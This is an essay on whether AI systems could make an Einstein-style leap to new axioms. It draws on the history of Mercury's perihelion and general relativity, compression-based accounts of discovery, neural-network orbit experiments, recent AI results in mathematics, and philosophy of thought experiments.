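In Newton's theory, a single planet orbiting the Sun follows the same ellipse forever. The pull of other planets slowly turns the ellipse, so the perihelion, its point nearest the Sun, moves forward. For Mercury, this effect is about 530 seconds of arc (each 1/3600 of a degree) per century, according to *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021).

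In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found that Mercury's perihelion was moving 38 seconds of arc per century faster than the other planets could explain. Simon Newcomb, an American astronomer, repeated the analysis with more observations and in 1895 put the excess at 41 seconds, with an uncertainty of 2. In 1915 Einstein used a value of 45 seconds, with an uncertainty of 5.

Le Verrier suggested that unseen matter, perhaps a planet (later called Vulcan), was circling the Sun inside Mercury's orbit. This was a sensible guess, because in 1846 he had correctly predicted Neptune's position from irregularities in Uranus's motion. Several people reported seeing Vulcan, but nobody could confirm the sightings, and by 1908 eclipse photographs had made it unlikely that a planet of the necessary size existed.

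Astronomers had other ways to explain Mercury's orbit. In 1894 Asaph Hall pointed out that the orbit would fit if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Newcomb adopted this provisionally, until better calculations of the Moon's motion ruled it out. In 1906 Hugo von Seeliger proposed clouds of dust near the Sun, and many astronomers accepted this explanation. Zahavy's account of Vulcan was therefore out of date by the time Einstein began, but he is right that astronomers tended to keep Newton's framework and add to it, as Hall and Seeliger both did.

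Mercury's excess over a century is a tiny angle, the width of a one-euro coin seen from 110 metres. It would hardly raise the loss when averaged over all the motions that Newton's theory predicts correctly. But an error is usually judged against the uncertainty of the measurement, and Newcomb's excess was about twenty times its uncertainty. Zahavy overlooks this when he says that Einstein had no statistically significant data to compress.

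The Einstein Papers Project also reports two other discrepancies in Newcomb's figures, of 5.0 and 10.2 arcseconds per century, in the directions in which the planes of Mercury's and Venus's orbits tilt. General relativity accounts for neither. A system that tried to remove every error in the astronomical tables of 1907 would have spent part of its effort on these two, and Seeliger's dust would have seemed a promising explanation because it could account for several discrepancies at once.

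### Mercury as target, test and confirmation

Einstein was thinking about Mercury almost from the beginning. According to MathPages' *Conquering the Perihelion*, he wrote to Conrad Habicht, his friend from the Olympia Academy, that he was working on a theory of gravity and hoped it would explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. The Einstein Papers Project's *The Einstein-Besso Manuscript* dates the letter to 24 December 1907.

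Einstein had the idea of the falling observer before he wrote this letter, so the letter does not show that Mercury prompted his search, which began with the conflict between gravity and special relativity. But within weeks of having the idea, he was considering a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that he expected the right theory to explain.

His 1913 theory failed to remove it. That June, Einstein and Besso calculated how far Mercury's perihelion should advance under the new equations. The manuscript gives 1,821 seconds per century, more than three times the effect of all the other planets combined, and beside it Einstein wrote "independently checked". They had used a mass for the Sun that was ten times too large, and the result depends on the square of that mass. With the correct mass, the theory gave 18 seconds. They looked for other effects that might supply the rest, including the Sun's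 rotation, but the effect of the rotation was far too small and in the wrong direction.

Einstein did not publish the result, and he kept the theory for two more years. Janssen and Renn consider this perfectly rational. A real prediction of 1,800 seconds would have refuted the theory, but one that explained less than half the gap was only disappointing. Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*, suggests a more specific reason. Because of errors in his calculation, Einstein believed the equations also held for a rotating observer. He could use similar approximations for rotation and for Mercury, so Weinstein thinks he expected further terms to correct the figure for Mercury as well.

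When Einstein discovered in September 1915 that the equations failed for rotation, he told Freundlich he had no doubt that the same fault affected the Mercury result. Historians disagree about how much each failure contributed. Janssen has argued that the rotation failure was decisive, while Weinstein thinks the two problems were too closely connected in Einstein's mind to separate. Einstein included the 18 seconds among his reasons when he explained the change to Arnold Sommerfeld that November.

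On 18 November 1915 he presented the new calculation. In modern notation, the perihelion advances in each orbit by the angle

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is Newton's constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the length of the ellipse and e a measure of how elongated it is. For Mercury this is about a tenth of a second of arc. The planet completes 415 orbits in a century, which makes 43 seconds. The 1913 theory gives five twelfths of that. Every quantity in the formula was known from other measurements, so Einstein had nothing to adjust. He later told a colleague that the result had given him heart palpitations, which is hard to reconcile with Zahavy's remark that Mercury was not considered important enough.

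The calculation also changed the theory. In 1913 Einstein and Besso had assumed that space around the Sun is flat. Under the new equations more of the numbers in the metric varied, and this variation affected Mercury's motion. Janssen and Renn say this freed Einstein from the assumption of flat space, a week before he published the final equations.

Zahavy's claim that Einstein had no error signal therefore describes the start of the search in 1907 fairly well, but its end poorly. By 1915 Einstein knew that his theory failed to account for a discrepancy of 43 arcseconds, and he used this in rejecting one set of equations and in gaining confidence in the next. But the discrepancy was a weak guide to new axioms, because dust, another planet or curved space could each explain it.

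### What a compressing system would have preferred

The two-part sum lets us estimate how much Mercury's orbit counted against Newton's theory. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, a prediction that misses by k standard deviations adds about 0.72k² bits to L(D|H). If we take Einstein's 45 ± 5 seconds at face value and treat 5 as the standard deviation, Newton's theory misses by nine standard deviations. This adds about 58 bits, roughly the space a computer needs for seven letters of plain text.

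Hall's exponent takes about 26 bits to write down with the necessary precision, which is less than the 58 bits saved by explaining Mercury's orbit. General relativity needs no extra number, but its definitions would take many times 58 bits in a code made for Newton's mechanics. These figures are rough, and a code with geometry built in would give a different answer. Still, they support Zahavy on the main point. A system that started with a Newtonian language and had only the planetary tables would have adjusted Newton's theory instead of arriving at general relativity.

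A real example of the same preference comes from 1913. Weinstein describes Nordström's rival theory as simpler than Einstein's and closer to special relativity. It also predicted that bodies of every material fall alike, and it accounted for Mercury's orbit no better than Einstein's did. On the evidence of that year, a compressing system should have chosen Nordström's theory. Einstein thought that theory had a serious flaw because it did not make rotation relative, a requirement he took from Mach rather than from any measurement.

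Zahavy himself raises a good reply on behalf of the compression view. Einstein was trying to unify gravity and inertia, and a unified theory is shorter because it needs fewer separate assumptions. L(H) measures that length, so the principle can favour a new theory even where the old one makes no errors.

The equality of inertial and gravitational mass is the obvious case. If the two were independent, a description of nature would have to list their ratio for every material. At Eötvös's precision of one part in a billion, each entry would take about 30 bits. A single line setting the ratio to 1 for all materials replaces the whole list. A compressing system would certainly find that line, but could then stop, because Newton's theory plus the line describes falling bodies as well as Einstein's does. Einstein was dissatisfied because the line had no explanation, but an unexplained rule adds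 no more to the length of the description than an explained one of the same length.

The equivalence principle also implied effects on light and clocks that no one had measured in 1907. Balani and Panda argue that compression does not reward a rule for correctly predicting such future observations, because it scores the rule only on data already collected. They overlook that a rule without exceptions is often shorter. "All physical processes behave alike in the two boxes" takes fewer words than a rule that covers falling bodies and leaves everything else open. Compression can therefore encourage a bold generalisation, although it does not protect against a false one.

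Zahavy answers the point about unification differently, saying that simplicity is often visible only afterwards and that Einstein went through abandoned tensors and wrong equations before reaching general relativity. Adopting non-Euclidean geometry first made the theory more complicated and only later made it simpler.

This is a strong objection to a system that improves its theory one small step at a time and rejects any step that lengthens the description. Such a system can get stuck on a theory that no small step shortens, even when a much shorter theory exists. The objection is weaker against the compression view itself, because L(H) + L(D|H) scores finished theories regardless of how anyone reached them. A search program can also keep longer candidates for a while in case they lead to a shorter theory, but it is hard to know which ones to keep. In 1912 Einstein had no field equations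 for his ten potentials, so nobody could have calculated the score.

Einstein used simplicity as a guide before he had the answer, so simplicity cannot be something he saw only in hindsight. But it also misled him, since the definition of the gravitational field that he later called a fateful prejudice was the simplest one available.

Renn best summarizes what the data contributed. He agrees with Zahavy that no phenomenon known in Einstein's time was beyond the reach of traditional physics. Yet he traces the later success of general relativity to knowledge that physicists, astronomers and mathematicians had collected over centuries, including Galileo's rule and Mercury's orbit. That knowledge consisted more of well-established agreement between theory and observation than of errors, so a system that learns only from its mistakes could learn little from it.

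### A network that predicts orbits

Zahavy adds that plentiful data would not have been enough either. He cites *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), in which Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a neural network that predicts planetary orbits also learns Newton's law of gravity. They had in mind the difference between Kepler, who could describe the orbits accurately, and Newton, whose law explained them and applied to much else.

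They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and turned the positions into sequences totaling 20 billion tokens. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on these sequences. The transformer had 109 million adjustable values and learned to predict the next position, scoring above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen, where 1 is a perfect fit.

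The researchers then trained it further to predict the strength of the gravitational force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and star and r is the distance between them. They ran a symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, on the network's answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A further check with only two bodies of similar mass also produced a wrong formula.

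A much simpler method recovered the correct law in all five samples when the researchers gave it the true masses, velocities and relative positions, so the task was possible with the right variables. Symbolic regression has to return some formula even for answers that follow no simple rule, and the network's answers probably followed none, so the five formulas should not be read as laws that the network had adopted.

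Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three 2025 language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the orbits of five planets, with 450 positions apiece, and the true force at ten of them, labelled only as an "outcome". Most of their predictions of the force at the remaining positions were poor. The models had surely read about Newton's law many times, so the test mainly shows that they did not recognise where to apply it. Newer models may do better. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says the team asked only whether AI had so far moved from prediction to understanding, not whether it could.

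The experiment is good evidence that accurate prediction does not guarantee the right axioms. It is weaker evidence against the compression view, because the researchers trained the network to reduce its prediction errors, which corresponds to L(D|H), and did not penalize its size. Writing down the network's 109 million values takes more than a billion bits, while a program for Newton's law takes perhaps a few thousand. An objective that included both parts of the sum would have strongly favored Newton's law.

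The experiment also differs from Einstein's situation. The simulated planets followed Newton's law exactly, and the network had as many examples as it could use. Mercury's anomaly shifts the planet's perihelion by less than ten thousand kilometres in a century. The network could not have detected this, because the researchers rounded positions to the nearest of 7,000 steps, each about two million kilometres wide.

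In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the failure to the rounding. The original network treated neighbouring steps as unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which ones were close together, and it never learned this well enough to calculate distances. Liu and colleagues gave their own networks plain coordinates instead and added random noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

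That produced a good model of the wrong kind. A network that could see the last 100 positions represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with a fit of 0.998, and the force less well, at about 0.9. It had followed Kepler. When the researchers let it see only two positions, the pattern reversed, and the fit for the force rose to 0.999. Two positions are enough to calculate the next one if the acceleration is known:

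next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

With so little of the orbit in view, the network could not fit an ellipse reliably and had to work out the acceleration.

Liu and colleagues conclude that simple design choices determine whether a network only fits curves or learns the physics. But the networks that saw more past positions predicted the orbits more accurately, so a system rewarded for accuracy alone would have kept Kepler's description. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew the form of Newton's laws. They also used the same star in every simulation, while the star's mass varied in the original experiment. Two positions give a planet's location and speed but not its star's mass, so limiting the network to two positions would not work in the original experiment unless the mass came from another source.

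They found the force by searching inside the network, which itself produced only positions. They suggest that a fully autonomous system would need another component to look for simple relationships among its internal values and write them as laws.

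## The deductive stage and the mathematics of 2026

Zahavy thinks language models could do most of what Einstein did between 1913 and 1915. Given Einstein's physical assumptions, they could plausibly derive general relativity and then work out the motion of Mercury's perihelion, which he calls a verifiable logical task once the field equations are fixed. He also thinks current systems could in theory have found Einstein's mistake about static fields by trying different subsets of the axioms.

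A theorem that David Lovelock proved in the early 1970s makes the first claim easier to believe. Suppose the left side of the field equations is a tensor that depends only on the metric and its first and second derivatives, and is consistent with the conservation of energy and momentum. Lovelock showed that in four dimensions the only possibility is the expression Einstein published on 25 November 1915, plus a constant multiple of the metric, which Einstein added in 1917 as the cosmological constant term. But Einstein didn't have this list of assumptions in 1913, when he was defending equations that held only in some coordinate systems.

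Searching through the subsets is less straightforward. Zahavy's seven principles have 127 non-empty subsets, few enough to check one by one, but each further assumption roughly doubles the number, and twenty assumptions give about a million. A program would also find more than one way to remove a contradiction. In Zurich, three of Einstein's requirements conflicted: equations based on the Ricci tensor, agreement with Newton for weak static fields, and flat space around the Sun. Giving up flat space leads towards general relativity. Einstein instead gave up the Ricci tensor, which leads to something like the Entwurf theory. Giving up agreement with Newton leads to a theory that predicts the wrong planetary orbits. The program would need experience, such as Mercury's orbit, to choose between the three.

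Zahavy adds that a model searching the literature for inconsistencies might detect that a constant speed of light doesn't fit Newton's absolute time, much as it would find a bug in a program, but that finding the inconsistency wouldn't resolve it. He also says that a theorem prover starts from a statement somebody wants proved, whereas Einstein was trying to build a predictive model of the world.

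### Experiments that come close

Nobody appears to have tested the concession directly. A test would be hard to design because large models have been trained on textbooks that contain derivations of the field equations, and a correct derivation might only reproduce one of those.

The closest experiment, described in *When a Language Model Learns to Derive Gravity*, concerns theories that modify Einstein's. Hell and Thiele connected Anthropic's model Claude to Maple, a program for algebra, and gave Claude a description of a theory of gravity, a general form for the metric and a complete worked example for a theory that physicists already understood. Claude then had to repeat the derivation for a slightly different theory and find the equations that govern small disturbances. With a detailed enough example, it solved most of the problems, sometimes in minutes. This is good evidence about the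 step from axioms to statements, though Hell and Thiele supplied the method as well as the axioms.

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, changed the laws of physics so that models could not rely on recall. The test used three worlds. In the first, F = mv, so a cart moves only while someone pushes it. The second follows Aristotle's mechanics, and the third, Decay World, has unfamiliar laws in four areas of physics. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to infer rules from ten to twelve everyday descriptions, state them precisely, predict what would happen in new situations and review their own work. They passed 6 of 15 runs in each of the first two worlds and none of 15 in Decay World.

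The errors in Decay World are the most relevant to Einstein. The models almost always predicted the right direction of change, but they often calculated the wrong amount because they reverted to ordinary physics. Einstein made a similar error when he carried flat space over from the old theory into the new one. When a run contained an error, the model missed it in its own review at least two-thirds of the time. Still, a pass also required the models to infer the rules correctly, so not every failure was one of deduction. All three models also now have successors.

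*TheoPhysEval* (2026) tests agents on problems from current research in theoretical physics. Many of the problems depend on published formulas, and the results indicate that the leading models have in effect memorised large parts of the literature. According to *TheoPhysEval*, agents working alone had not made a notable breakthrough in the field as of October.

### From school olympiads to open problems

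Zahavy's evidence for AI's deductive ability in January 2026 came mostly from competitions. AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and Gemini, GPT-5 and DeepSeekMath-V2 reached gold in 2025. A system called Aristotle also produced verified solutions to some open research questions.

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks that every step follows from the ones before. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes the system as starting from a statement and searching for a path of correct intermediate statements that leads to the theorem, and calls the compiler an "incorruptible referee". The compiler accepts or rejects each attempt, and the system can learn from the result, whereas Einstein had no comparable check for his axioms.

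By April, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Aristotle and another system, AxiomProver, had each written Lean solutions to open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In September Claude completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that the proof took eleven days and came to some fourteen million lines. It built partly on an existing community project. In October the company Axiom Math announced a machine-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages, and the check found errors in it, most of them minor. In both cases people had already found the argument, and the AI had to translate it and fill the gaps, which is the closest work in this list to pure deduction.

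Other results answered open questions. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, and Claude helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations followed in September. In early December, a Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem by constructing an operator on an infinite-dimensional space that maps no closed subspace into itself except the trivial ones. Two days later, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture with spaces that can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

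### What the AI had to find

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and two equilateral triangles that share a side give five. For large n, a square grid gives many such pairs if its spacing is chosen well. In a grid with whole-number coordinates, a point near the middle has four neighbours at distance 1 but twelve at distance 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid by a factor of five puts those twelve at distance 1.

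Longer distances in larger grids do even better, but the gain per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better than this, and the OpenAI model found arrangements that do. To get there it combined techniques from two different fields of mathematics, according to Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*

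The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about maps given by polynomial formulas. It stated that if the Jacobian determinant, the factor by which a map stretches small volumes near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere, then other polynomials can undo the map. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, record that Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions on 19 July and credited Claude Fable 5 with the discovery.

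Checking such a counterexample is easy. A computer algebra program multiplies out the determinant to confirm that it is constant, then checks that two different points map to the same point. But the conjecture doesn't indicate which three polynomials to try, and mathematicians had found none that worked in more than eighty years. The successful polynomials looked opaque at first, and Shalyt and colleagues report that a geometric explanation came only afterwards.

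The Navier–Stokes equations describe the velocity u of a fluid that cannot be compressed:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f.

The left side is the acceleration of the fluid. On the right, p is the pressure, ν measures the fluid's internal friction and f is an outside force, all scaled by the density. OpenAI's result is that with some smooth force, a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. One can put any flow whose speed becomes infinite into the equation and define f as whatever is left over, but that f normally becomes infinite too. A valid example needs a flow whose infinite terms cancel so exactly that f stays smooth, and the equation doesn't show how to find one.

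OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to produce the proof. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, stresses the earlier human research and the controversy that followed, so it is uncertain how much of the idea was the AI's own. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) notes that OpenAI released a Lean version with the proof, so its correctness is not in doubt.

### Is finding a proof a form of deduction?

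In Zahavy's scheme, all these results belong to the deductive stage because they follow from axioms that mathematicians already accept. The search is in one sense mechanical, since a program could list every possible proof in order of length, check each one, and eventually reach a proof of any provable theorem. But if there are fifty possible steps at each point, there are about 10³⁴ chains of twenty steps, and research proofs are far longer, so a practical system has to judge which steps are promising. AlphaProof's network learned to do this from earlier attempts, which is induction in Zahavy's sense.

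Choosing a lemma, an intermediate statement used to prove a theorem, looks more like abduction. If the lemma were true, the theorem would follow, so the lemma is worth trying. This reasoning has the form of Peirce's 1903 formula for abduction, but it starts from a result one wants to prove instead of a surprising fact.

Peirce noticed this problem himself and distinguished deductions that use only what the statement mentions from "theorematic" ones, which introduce something new. To prove that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, Euclid extends one side and draws a line parallel to another. The theorem mentions neither line, but Peirce still called the proof deduction because the conclusion follows necessarily once the lines are there. Zahavy can follow Peirce and keep the label, but his deductive stage then includes a good deal of invention. He can therefore deny language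 models only the ability to create axioms, not creativity in general.

It is hard to tell from the announcements how often these searches succeed, because companies publish their successes and not their failures. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore gave five AI systems the same 68 open Erdős problems, chosen for interest and difficulty, with $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3 per cent), and the others solved none. OpenAI presumably spent far more than $300 on Navier–Stokes, so this test measures only what a modest search can do.

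### Four routes to new mathematics

In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Silvère Gangloff tries to say more exactly which kinds of invention LLMs can achieve. He describes four routes by which mathematicians have arrived at new concepts and divides three of them into an easier part and a harder part. He doesn't divide the fourth, borrowing from the sciences, because he thinks it depends on progress with world models.

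| Route | Historical example | What he thinks current systems can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexive: turn an existing practice into an object of study | Turing and the clerk with a rulebook; Boole and the rules of reasoning | Score a proposed formalisation, but not pick the practice to formalise |
| Analogical: borrow a structure from the sciences | Entropy; Fourier's analysis of heat | Not this yet, but perhaps once world models capture real physical understanding |
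| Problem-driven: create a concept while solving a problem | Galois and the theory of groups | Find an example or counterexample, but not a new kind of object |
| Bridging: connect distant fields | Algebraic and geometric descriptions of knots | Spot a link between known quantities, but not build the missing theory |

Galois's case shows what he means by a new kind of object. By 1824 Niels Abel had shown that no general formula with roots solves every equation of the fifth degree, but nobody knew why some of these equations can still be solved with roots. Évariste Galois attached to each equation a group of permutations of its solutions and showed that the structure of the group determines whether the equation can be solved this way. Collecting more solved equations would not have given that answer, however many there were.

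Gangloff thinks the four routes are probably not interchangeable, so a system that is good at one may not be good at another. From the pattern of results, he conjectures that the gaps arise because current systems recombine known moves in a space that the problem has already defined, such as sets of points. He says this would be wrong if a system proposed a new category of object that later proved useful. He expects such a concept to be short and widely reused, whereas a counterexample tends to be long and useful only for its own problem.

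The results since August fit his description well. In each case, people had already specified what kind of object to look for: a flow and a force for the Navier–Stokes problem, an operator for the invariant subspace problem, and a space for the Poincaré conjecture. But famous open problems often take this form, and the pattern may partly reflect which problems companies choose to attempt.

His line between an example and a new kind of object is also less sharp than it looks. He counts non-Euclidean geometry as a new kind of object, yet in 1868 Eugenio Beltrami used an example to show that it is consistent. In Beltrami's model, the plane is the inside of a circle and the straight lines are its chords. Given a chord and a point not on it, many chords pass through the point without meeting the first chord, so Euclid's parallel postulate fails. With a suitable definition of distance and angle,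 Euclid's other assumptions still hold. A search program might find this model if someone asked for it, but for most of two thousand years mathematicians tried to prove the postulate instead.

Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked with Vafa on the orbit experiment, considers the unit distance result a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions rather than simply trying everything. He adds that it still drew together ideas from the existing literature, whereas Einstein's breakthrough came from something seemingly unrelated. The Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* (2026) reports his views from a feature in *Nature* in its article *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*.

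If Mullainathan is right about the abstractions, a search for an example can also produce new concepts, and Gangloff's easier and harder parts are not fully separate. Gangloff's test is whether anyone reuses the concepts, which will take years to find out. The contrast with Einstein is weaker, since he too drew on existing work, including Ricci's tensors and Mach's discussion of Newton's bucket.

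### From proofs to axioms in physics

Zahavy expects the jump in mathematics to start from formal systems instead of physical experience. He suggests that it might be grounded in high-dimensional topology, or that goals such as generality or minimality might guide the work. This qualification keeps the proofs of 2026 from refuting his argument, but it also weakens the argument, because a language model has plenty of access to formal systems even though it has no body. Either it can jump in mathematics, and "structurally incapable" is too strong, or it cannot, for some reason other than a lack of physical experience.

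None of these proofs changed an axiom. The new result leaves the nineteenth-century Navier–Stokes equations as they were. Physicists already know that the equations must fail at some point, because they treat a fluid as continuous and ignore its molecules. An infinite speed therefore gives physicists less reason to replace them than the infinite energy that classical physics predicted for a warm oven, which Balani and Panda think forced Planck to act. Lean can confirm that the infinity follows from the equations, but it can't determine whether physics needs a new law. Work closer to fundamental physics has so far also relied on existing axioms. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* describes a formal proof that a simple quantum field satisfies the Glimm–Jaffe axioms, a list of conditions that people had already drawn up.

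The ability to find counterexamples would still have been useful to Einstein. In 1913 he believed that static gravitational fields leave space flat, and a single counterexample would have removed that obstacle two years earlier. But nobody had published his assumption as an open question, as Erdős had done with his conjecture.

Shalyt and colleagues divide discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new frameworks. General relativity is a framework, and the formula Karl Schwarzschild derived from it for the space around a star is a solution. As of July, they could not name a framework that an AI had discovered. They propose a theorem prover that works in reverse. An AI would suggest temporary axioms, use algebra software to deduce their consequences, check these against data and one another, and revise the axioms whenever it found a contradiction.

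Contradictions would then serve as the error signal that Zahavy says Einstein lacked. In 1907, special relativity clearly contradicted Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantaneously. But Poincaré and Minkowski also knew of this contradiction, and they removed it by making gravity travel at the speed of light.

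## The jump: does it need simulated physical experience?

Unlike Poincaré and Minkowski, Einstein responded to the conflict between gravity and special relativity by proposing that gravity and acceleration have the same effects. Zahavy credits this step to what he calls embodied simulation, in which Einstein imagined himself inside a physical scene, including how it would feel, and took a new axiom from the imagined experience. Zahavy thinks a language model cannot do the same because it has no physical experience to draw on.

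### An imagined observation and its explanation

In Zahavy's account, Einstein began the thought experiment by imagining how objects fall in the accelerated box. In the second stage, he looked for an explanation. Zahavy says that existing language had no words for the explanation Einstein needed, so Einstein relied on a "physical prior", his memory of what weight feels like. The imagined feeling of acceleration was indistinguishable from the remembered feeling of gravity, so he inferred that acceleration and gravity were the same phenomenon.

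AI research has partial counterparts to both stages. Zahavy's example for the first is test-time reinforcement learning, in which a system invents variations of a hard problem and trains on them before returning to the original. AlphaProof did this with olympiad problems. But a variation on a problem in chess or mathematics keeps the same rules, whereas Einstein's variation, in Zahavy's view, required new ones.

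Zahavy uses the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI for the second stage. He accepts that they test the kind of inference Einstein made, but says they leave out the physical sensation that came before it.

This comparison weakens his conclusion. In December 2024 François Chollet, who devised the puzzles, reported that a version of OpenAI's o3 model had solved 76 per cent of a hidden set of the original ones, and 88 per cent with far more computing power. If the puzzles test abductive reasoning, language models could already do a good deal of it a year before Zahavy wrote that they have no mechanism for it. Chollet's team has since made harder editions. ARC-AGI-3, which it previewed in July 2025, consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. That comes closer to experimenting, but nothing in the games has weight. Zahavy therefore has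 to show that the feeling of weight gave Einstein something that acting and watching could not.

### Thinking through doing

Zahavy classes Einstein's method as manipulative abduction, which means forming hypotheses by acting on things or models of them. One of Magnani's (2001) examples in *Thinking through Doing* comes from Galileo, whose anatomist handles a corpse and learns things that philosophers cannot find in their "world of paper". A more ordinary case is someone who turns a key back and forth in a stiff lock and uses the resistance they feel, which they could not have worked out beforehand, to gradually form an idea of what is jamming it.

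Magnani (2003), in *Epistemic Mediators and Manipulative Abduction in Model-Based Reasoning*, contrasts manipulative abduction with theoretical abduction, which takes place in the head and uses either sentences or internal models such as remembered pictures. On that division, a box that Einstein only imagined is an internal model and falls under theoretical abduction. The Zurich Notebook is a better example of manipulative abduction, because Einstein wrote out expressions in it, transformed them and reacted to what he saw on the page. Magnani applies the term to geometrical diagrams that helped mathematicians discover non-Euclidean geometry.

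So manipulative abduction, as Magnani defines it, does not require a feeling of weight. An AI agent that writes a program, runs it and changes its hypothesis after reading the output is also working on something external. But Galileo's anatomist has an advantage over both the agent and Einstein. Nobody designed the corpse, so it could contain something no one had thought of. Einstein could learn from his imagined box only what followed from his existing beliefs.

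### What Einstein told Hadamard

To show that Einstein did not think in language, Zahavy quotes his remark that words "do not seem to play any role in my mechanism of thought". Einstein wrote this to the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who was asking colleagues how they worked and published the reply in a 1945 book. Einstein added that he thought in signs and more or less clear images, which he could combine at will and which were "of visual and some of muscular type". Zahavy leaves this out, although the word "muscular" supports his argument better than the sentence he quotes.

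Einstein's reply describes his thinking in general, and he wrote it nearly forty years after his 1907 idea. He had also warned people not to trust what theorists say about their own methods. Even if the description is accurate, it does not separate him from a language model as clearly as Zahavy suggests. A model takes in and produces tokens, but in between it computes with long lists of numbers, which are not words either. The real difference is that a model has no muscles, and Einstein does not explain in the reply what his muscles contributed.

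### The Chinese Room and the dictionary

Zahavy also argues more generally that a language model's symbols have no connection to the things they stand for. He compares language models to the "Chinese Room", a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and receives questions in Chinese. A rulebook specifies which characters to send back in reply to those that come in. The answers are so good that people outside believe they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but the person inside understands none of the Chinese.

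In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned this into what he called the symbol grounding problem. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them refer to. Harnad proposed connecting some basic words directly to what a learner can see and touch, and defining the others in terms of those. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can pick out a zebra at first sight after hearing that it looks like a horse with stripes.

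But Searle's argument is about understanding, not performance. By assumption, the person in the room answers as well as a native speaker. If someone outside asks what might make all bodies fall alike, the reply will be as good as a Chinese physicist's, however little the person inside understands. So even if language models are Chinese Rooms, they might still be able to produce a new axiom. To show that they can't, Zahavy needs the further premise that finding new axioms requires grounded concepts.

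Harnad's zebra suggests that some grounding can be second-hand. Balani and Panda cite a similar point from Floridi and colleagues, who say that language models work with symbols people have already grounded but don't count this as the models grounding anything themselves. Yet Einstein also relied on other people's contact with the world, since he had not done Eötvös's experiments and no one can feel a difference of one part in a billion.

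The best argument for the missing premise is that concepts learned from other people carry those people's theoretical assumptions. Physics texts in 1907 treated a gravitational field as something that either exists at a place or doesn't, regardless of the observer. Einstein had to change that concept, and a system that had learned it only from those texts might have kept using it the old way. This makes the jump harder for such a system, but not impossible, because physicists had learned the concept from the same texts.

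### How thought experiments produce knowledge

Philosophers disagree about how anyone can learn about nature by imagining a scene. Norton (2004), in *On Thought Experiments*, holds that thought experiments are ordinary arguments in picturesque form. Their premises come from experience, their conclusions follow by deduction or induction, and the colourful details make them persuasive without adding support. He says he has yet to find one in science that he could not rewrite as an argument.

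He also argues from the fact that thought experiments can go wrong. Suppose someone cuts a long rod out of a metal plate, leaving a slot that it fits exactly. In empty space, the rod then moves at an angle towards the slot while staying parallel to it. Seen from the plate, the rod is shortened, as special relativity requires, and passes through easily. Seen from the rod, the slot is moving and is therefore shortened, so the rod seems too long to fit. Since the rod cannot both pass and not pass, someone might wrongly conclude that moving bodies do not really shrink.

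Norton writes this out in numbered lines and finds the false premise, which is that the scene seen from the rod is simply the first scene with the two objects exchanged. Special relativity also changes the angle between them, so they are no longer parallel, and the rod passes through because it is tilted. The mental picture doesn't show this, and a physicist discovers it by calculating. Norton concludes that people can rely on thought experiments only because they can check them the way they check arguments.

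The philosopher James Robert Brown believes that a few thought experiments do more than this and give people direct insight into the laws of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* describes his favourite example, which comes from Galileo. If heavy bodies fell faster than light ones, a musket ball tied to a cannonball should slow the cannonball down. But the pair is heavier than the cannonball alone, so it should also fall faster. The contradiction disappears if all bodies fall at the same speed. Brown says Galileo learned this without new data, but accepts that such insights can be mistaken.

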